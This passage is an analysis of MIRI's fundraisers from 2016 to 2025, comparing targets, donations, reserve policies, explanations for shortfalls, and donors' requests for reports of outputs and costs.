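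The extra money made this affordable, but the plan also depended on the change in research. MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) explains that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new projects, whereas MIRI had previously known how to use only a rather unusual kind of researcher. Blake Borgeson, a major donor in 2016, joined MIRI's board and helped with recruitment. MIRI also decided it should hold a year and a half of runway instead of one year, because it was now larger. In November 2016, Soares had thought MIRI might have to build a longer runway before it could hire many people, but a year later it was planning to do both at once.

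## How does 2016 compare with MIRI's later fundraisers?

MIRI has held four public fundraisers since 2016. It raised twice its top target in 2017, passed the lower of two targets in 2018, and fell well short in 2019 and 2025. All four ended on 31 December, while the 2016 fundraiser closed two months before the main season for giving.

| Fundraiser | Targets | Raised | Donors | MIRI's explanation |
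|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, September–October | $750,000, $1 million, $1.25 million | $589,248 | 251 | Many donors were waiting for the end of the year |
| 2017, December | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 | Very large gifts, with 66% of the money in cryptocurrency |
| 2018, November–December | $500,000, $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 | Matching campaigns helped make up for low cryptocurrency prices |
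| 2019, December | $1 million | $601,120 | over 259 | Eight possible factors, unranked |
| 2025, December | $6 million, $10 million | $1,802,437, plus $1.6 million in matching | about 350 | Uncertainty after six years without a fundraiser, a new strategy, weak cryptocurrency prices |

The donor counts are only roughly comparable, because in 2019 and 2025 MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person.

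MIRI raised almost the same amount in its 2016 and 2019 fundraisers, but it was a much larger organisation by 2019. The 2016 money would have paid for about 3.4 months of the next year's planned spending, and the 2019 money for only one month. The larger budget also made the 2019 shortfall less serious. MIRI missed its target by $399,000, or 40 per cent, but that was about three weeks of planned spending, compared with four weeks in 2016. The 2025 shortfall of $2.6 million was nearly four months.

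### Two good years

MIRI was more cautious about timing in 2017. It assumed that about a third of the money it would receive by the start of 2019, excluding Open Philanthropy's, would arrive during the December fundraiser, compared with the four fifths it had assumed in 2016. The two shares cover different periods, and the second includes most of two Decembers, but the new assumption allowed for a far larger share to arrive at other times. MIRI also excluded surprise gifts because it thought it unwise to count on them.

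MIRI then received several very large gifts. Vitalik Buterin, inventor and co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970, and Christian Calderon gave $367,575. Their gifts made up 45 per cent of the total. Three professional poker players added $300,000 by matching other people's donations.

Cryptocurrency prices were much lower during the 2018 fundraiser than a year earlier, and only about 6 per cent of the money came from cryptocurrency holders, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review*. Other donations came to roughly $850,000 in 2017 and $895,000 in 2018. The total therefore fell by $1.55 million almost entirely because cryptocurrency gifts fell, although matching campaigns supported the 2018 figure.

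MIRI still counted 2018 as a success, partly because of how it had set the targets. MIRI (2018) wanted to raise enough each year to pay for the next. It had received about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or $5.5 million at the top of its range. Its two targets, $500,000 and $1.2 million, equal the gaps between the money received and those two spending figures. MIRI would have narrowly missed the following year's $1 million target in 2018, and it would have met the $500,000 target in 2019. Whether a fundraiser counts as a miss depends on MIRI's reserves and plans as well as on how much donors give.

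The surplus from 2017 sped up MIRI's growth. MIRI used it to recruit more widely and spent about $3.5 million in 2018, a sum it had not expected to reach until 2019. Hiring took longer. By November 2018, MIRI had added only two of the ten research staff it wanted within two years, but by the end of 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth due to start in February.

### Eight explanations for 2019

In 2016 Soares relied mainly on one explanation, and the December donations tested it within weeks. The 2019 fundraiser ended on the last day of the year, so MIRI could not hope for later giving-season donations to make up the shortfall. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists eight factors that might have contributed to it, but MIRI did not know how much each one mattered.

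Some of them concerned the donors' own circumstances. Ether was worth far less than in 2017, and some donors told MIRI they were waiting for a better price. Changes to US tax law in 2018 had led some supporters to adjust the size and timing of their gifts. Others had chosen well-paid work in order to donate, but had since left it to work directly on the problems they cared about. MIRI had also tended to tell supporters that money was more useful now than later, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019.

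Other factors concerned MIRI itself. Its budget had grown so much that donors may have thought an extra dollar would achieve less there than elsewhere. It also kept most of its new research private, and several donors said they disagreed with this policy or could not compare MIRI with other charities without more published work.

The last two factors were fewer matching campaigns and bad luck with large donors. One to four large donors strongly affected the result each year, and many of them gave only once or irregularly. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000, and only two people gave more than $50,000.

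MIRI's figures allow a slightly more detailed comparison than its review gave. In 2018, matching provided about $350,000, or 37 per cent of the money raised. In 2019, Facebook matched $45,915, and MIRI did not report how much employers added. If employers matched about as much as in 2018 ($62,000), then matching fell by roughly $245,000, about 70 per cent of the total drop between the two years. Donors' own gifts would have fallen from about $600,000 to $490,000.

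The lack of matching is therefore the best-supported explanation for the drop from 2018, while a few large cryptocurrency gifts explain most of the difference from 2017. The private research may also have contributed. The evidence for this is unusually direct, since donors raised it themselves, but nobody knows how much money they withheld because of it.

The 2019 shortfall had little effect on MIRI's finances. MIRI had wanted to enter 2020 with enough reserves to cover 1.25 to 1.5 years at a budget of $6.8 million (MIRI, 2019). It had enough for 1.2 to 1.4 years and said it could proceed with most of its growth plans.

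### Six years without a fundraiser

MIRI soon received much larger sums. Open Philanthropy granted it about $7.7 million in 2020, and in 2021 the anonymous Ethereum investor gave $15.6 million and Buterin gave $4.4 million. Together these came to $27.7 million, or about four years of spending. The investor allowed MIRI to spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025.

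Two of these three contributions came from cryptocurrency holders. This fits the report that some donors in 2019 were waiting for prices to rise, although MIRI did not identify those donors. If they included either of these two, the 2019 shortfall was also partly due to timing, but the wait was more than a year rather than the few weeks in 2016.

MIRI also needed less money, because its research had gone badly. Donors in 2016 had mostly funded mathematics that MIRI published, but from 2018 they mostly funded research that it did not disclose by default, including work by its new engineers. Soares reported at the end of 2019 that progress had been slower than expected. By MIRI's later account, he wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI began to scale the research back, and its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022.

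MIRI (2023) then announced that technical research was no longer its top priority. It had concluded that researchers were very unlikely to learn how to make advanced AI safe in time to prevent human extinction. MIRI (2024) said its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Many of the comments on its 2024 strategy update were supportive of the change, but one person expected MIRI to gain little political influence and discourage people from doing technical work.

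MIRI planned to hold a fundraiser in 2024 but decided against it when it found that it would end the year with $16 million, enough to operate for just over two years. It had spent less than expected, and its investments had done well. MIRI still invited donations, partly to find out whether the people who had paid for its research in 2019 would also pay for communication and policy. One reader complained that MIRI's post contained barely any details of what it had done that year. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the post was light on details and said donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the next year.

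### From one year of reserves to two

Over the same period MIRI raised its standard for a safe runway. The standard was a year in 2016 and a year and a half in 2017. In 2019 MIRI aimed for the same or slightly less, and by 2024 it wanted at least two years. MIRI (2025) explained that this made it easier to hire, to start long projects, and to balance fundraising against its other work.

MIRI's reserve standard rose from one year of spending to two, and its budget grew as well. One year at the 2017 budget was about $2.1 million. Two years at the median budget of $8 million for 2026 came to $16 million, almost eight times as much. MIRI expected to end 2025 with $10 million if it raised nothing more, so it set its fundraising target at the remaining $6 million.

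That $10 million would have lasted 15 months, slightly longer than the 14 months of runway MIRI had at the start of the 2016 fundraiser. By the old standard of one year, MIRI would have had $2 million to spare. It had good reasons for wanting more, since it was planning to grow and did not know who would support its new work. But the 2025 target was large mostly because MIRI had decided to hold more money, and it was not a forecast of what donors would give. MIRI called the goal ambitious and said reaching it would take a major increase in support.

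### The 2025 fundraiser

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on humanity's long-term survival, offered to match the first $1.6 million that donors gave by 31 December. Donors would have to give the other $4.4 million, including the matched gifts. MIRI's main recent product was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Its governance team had also drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. MIRI had published nothing for donors like its mathematics of 2016.

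Money for the 2025 fundraiser came late, as it had in 2016, when more than a third arrived in the last four days. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), donors gave $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on the last day. This means 71 per cent of the direct donations came in the final week.

In 2025, the deadline for matching donations added to the late rush. By Christmas Eve, donors had given less than a third of the amount needed to secure the full match, and any part not secured by New Year would be lost. MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million, almost exactly enough. Cheques, employers' contributions and other late-processed gifts later raised the total to $1.8 million. Many donors seem to have aimed to secure the full match and paid less attention to the $6 million target.

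MIRI's explanation was much shorter than in 2019. MIRI said it had been highly uncertain how much support to expect, because it had not held a fundraiser for six years and both its strategy and the world had changed. In a footnote, it added that cryptocurrency prices had been falling or low for much of the last quarter, which may have reduced gifts from people who held it. The uncertainty explains why MIRI could not predict the result, but it is not in itself a reason for donors to give less.

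The change of strategy could have attracted donors or driven them away. About 195 of the donors were new, and they gave 38 per cent of the money. The 155 returning donors gave 62 per cent, or about $7,200 each, twice the average for new donors. MIRI evidently attracted people to its new work, but these figures do not measure how many former supporters stopped giving because of it.

MIRI called its 2025 fundraiser the strongest in its history, which is true only if matching funds count. Without them, donors gave $1.8 million in 2025, less than the roughly $2.2 million they gave in 2017, even before adjusting for inflation.

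### Closing the gap

The closest parallel with 2016 is that the missing money arrived soon after the deadline. MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising funds, but in January an anonymous donor contacted it and gave $2.9 million to meet the goal. Shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million.

The recovery in late 2016 came from many existing supporters giving roughly as they had before, which was useful evidence that donors as a group were reliable. In 2026 one person closed the gap, and two people together gave nearly four times as much as the whole fundraiser raised, including the match. These gifts made MIRI's finances much safer, but they are poor evidence of how much it could raise from the public in another year. They resemble the surprise gifts that MIRI left out of its calculations in 2017.

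### Requests for results and costs

A reader of the 2025 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and its budget for the last several years. The reader thought withholding research might be reasonable when asking a few large private donors for money, but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. The reader added that even for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could report how many hours they had taken or whether they were ongoing.

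A MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason for the missing lists. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. The employee said that some donors were happy to pay for that, and that those who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give less.

The reader was not satisfied and pointed to several other charities that change their plans often but still explain to donors what worked. The employee, now giving a personal opinion, named the agent foundations team and the book as clear successes. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee could not offer a comparison with past work to help outsiders judge future projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done.

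The appeal gave somewhat more detail than this exchange might suggest. It described the book and the governance team's work at some length, and split the projected 2026 budget into about $2.6 million for operations, $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. But it gave only total spending for past years, and it gave no costs for individual projects. The reader seems right on this point, since MIRI can be free to choose new projects and still report what the old ones cost.

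There is no way to tell how much this cost MIRI in 2025, and the gifts in early 2026 made it less urgent. MIRI said the gifts and the fundraiser together had roughly tripled its reserves. Adding the gifts to the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold gives about $26 million before any spending in 2026, enough for more than three years at the median budget.

MIRI has since expanded its public work. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel where its writers publish daily news and commentary about AI. In November, MIRI launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with a video intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) welcomed the investment but doubted that the video would persuade newcomers, because it doesn't define superintelligence or explain why it would be dangerous.

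The 2025 appeal appeared on 1 December. On 3 December 2026, none of the six newest posts on the front page of MIRI's blog was about a fundraiser. MIRI could still announce one before the end of the year, but it needs one much less than it did a year earlier.
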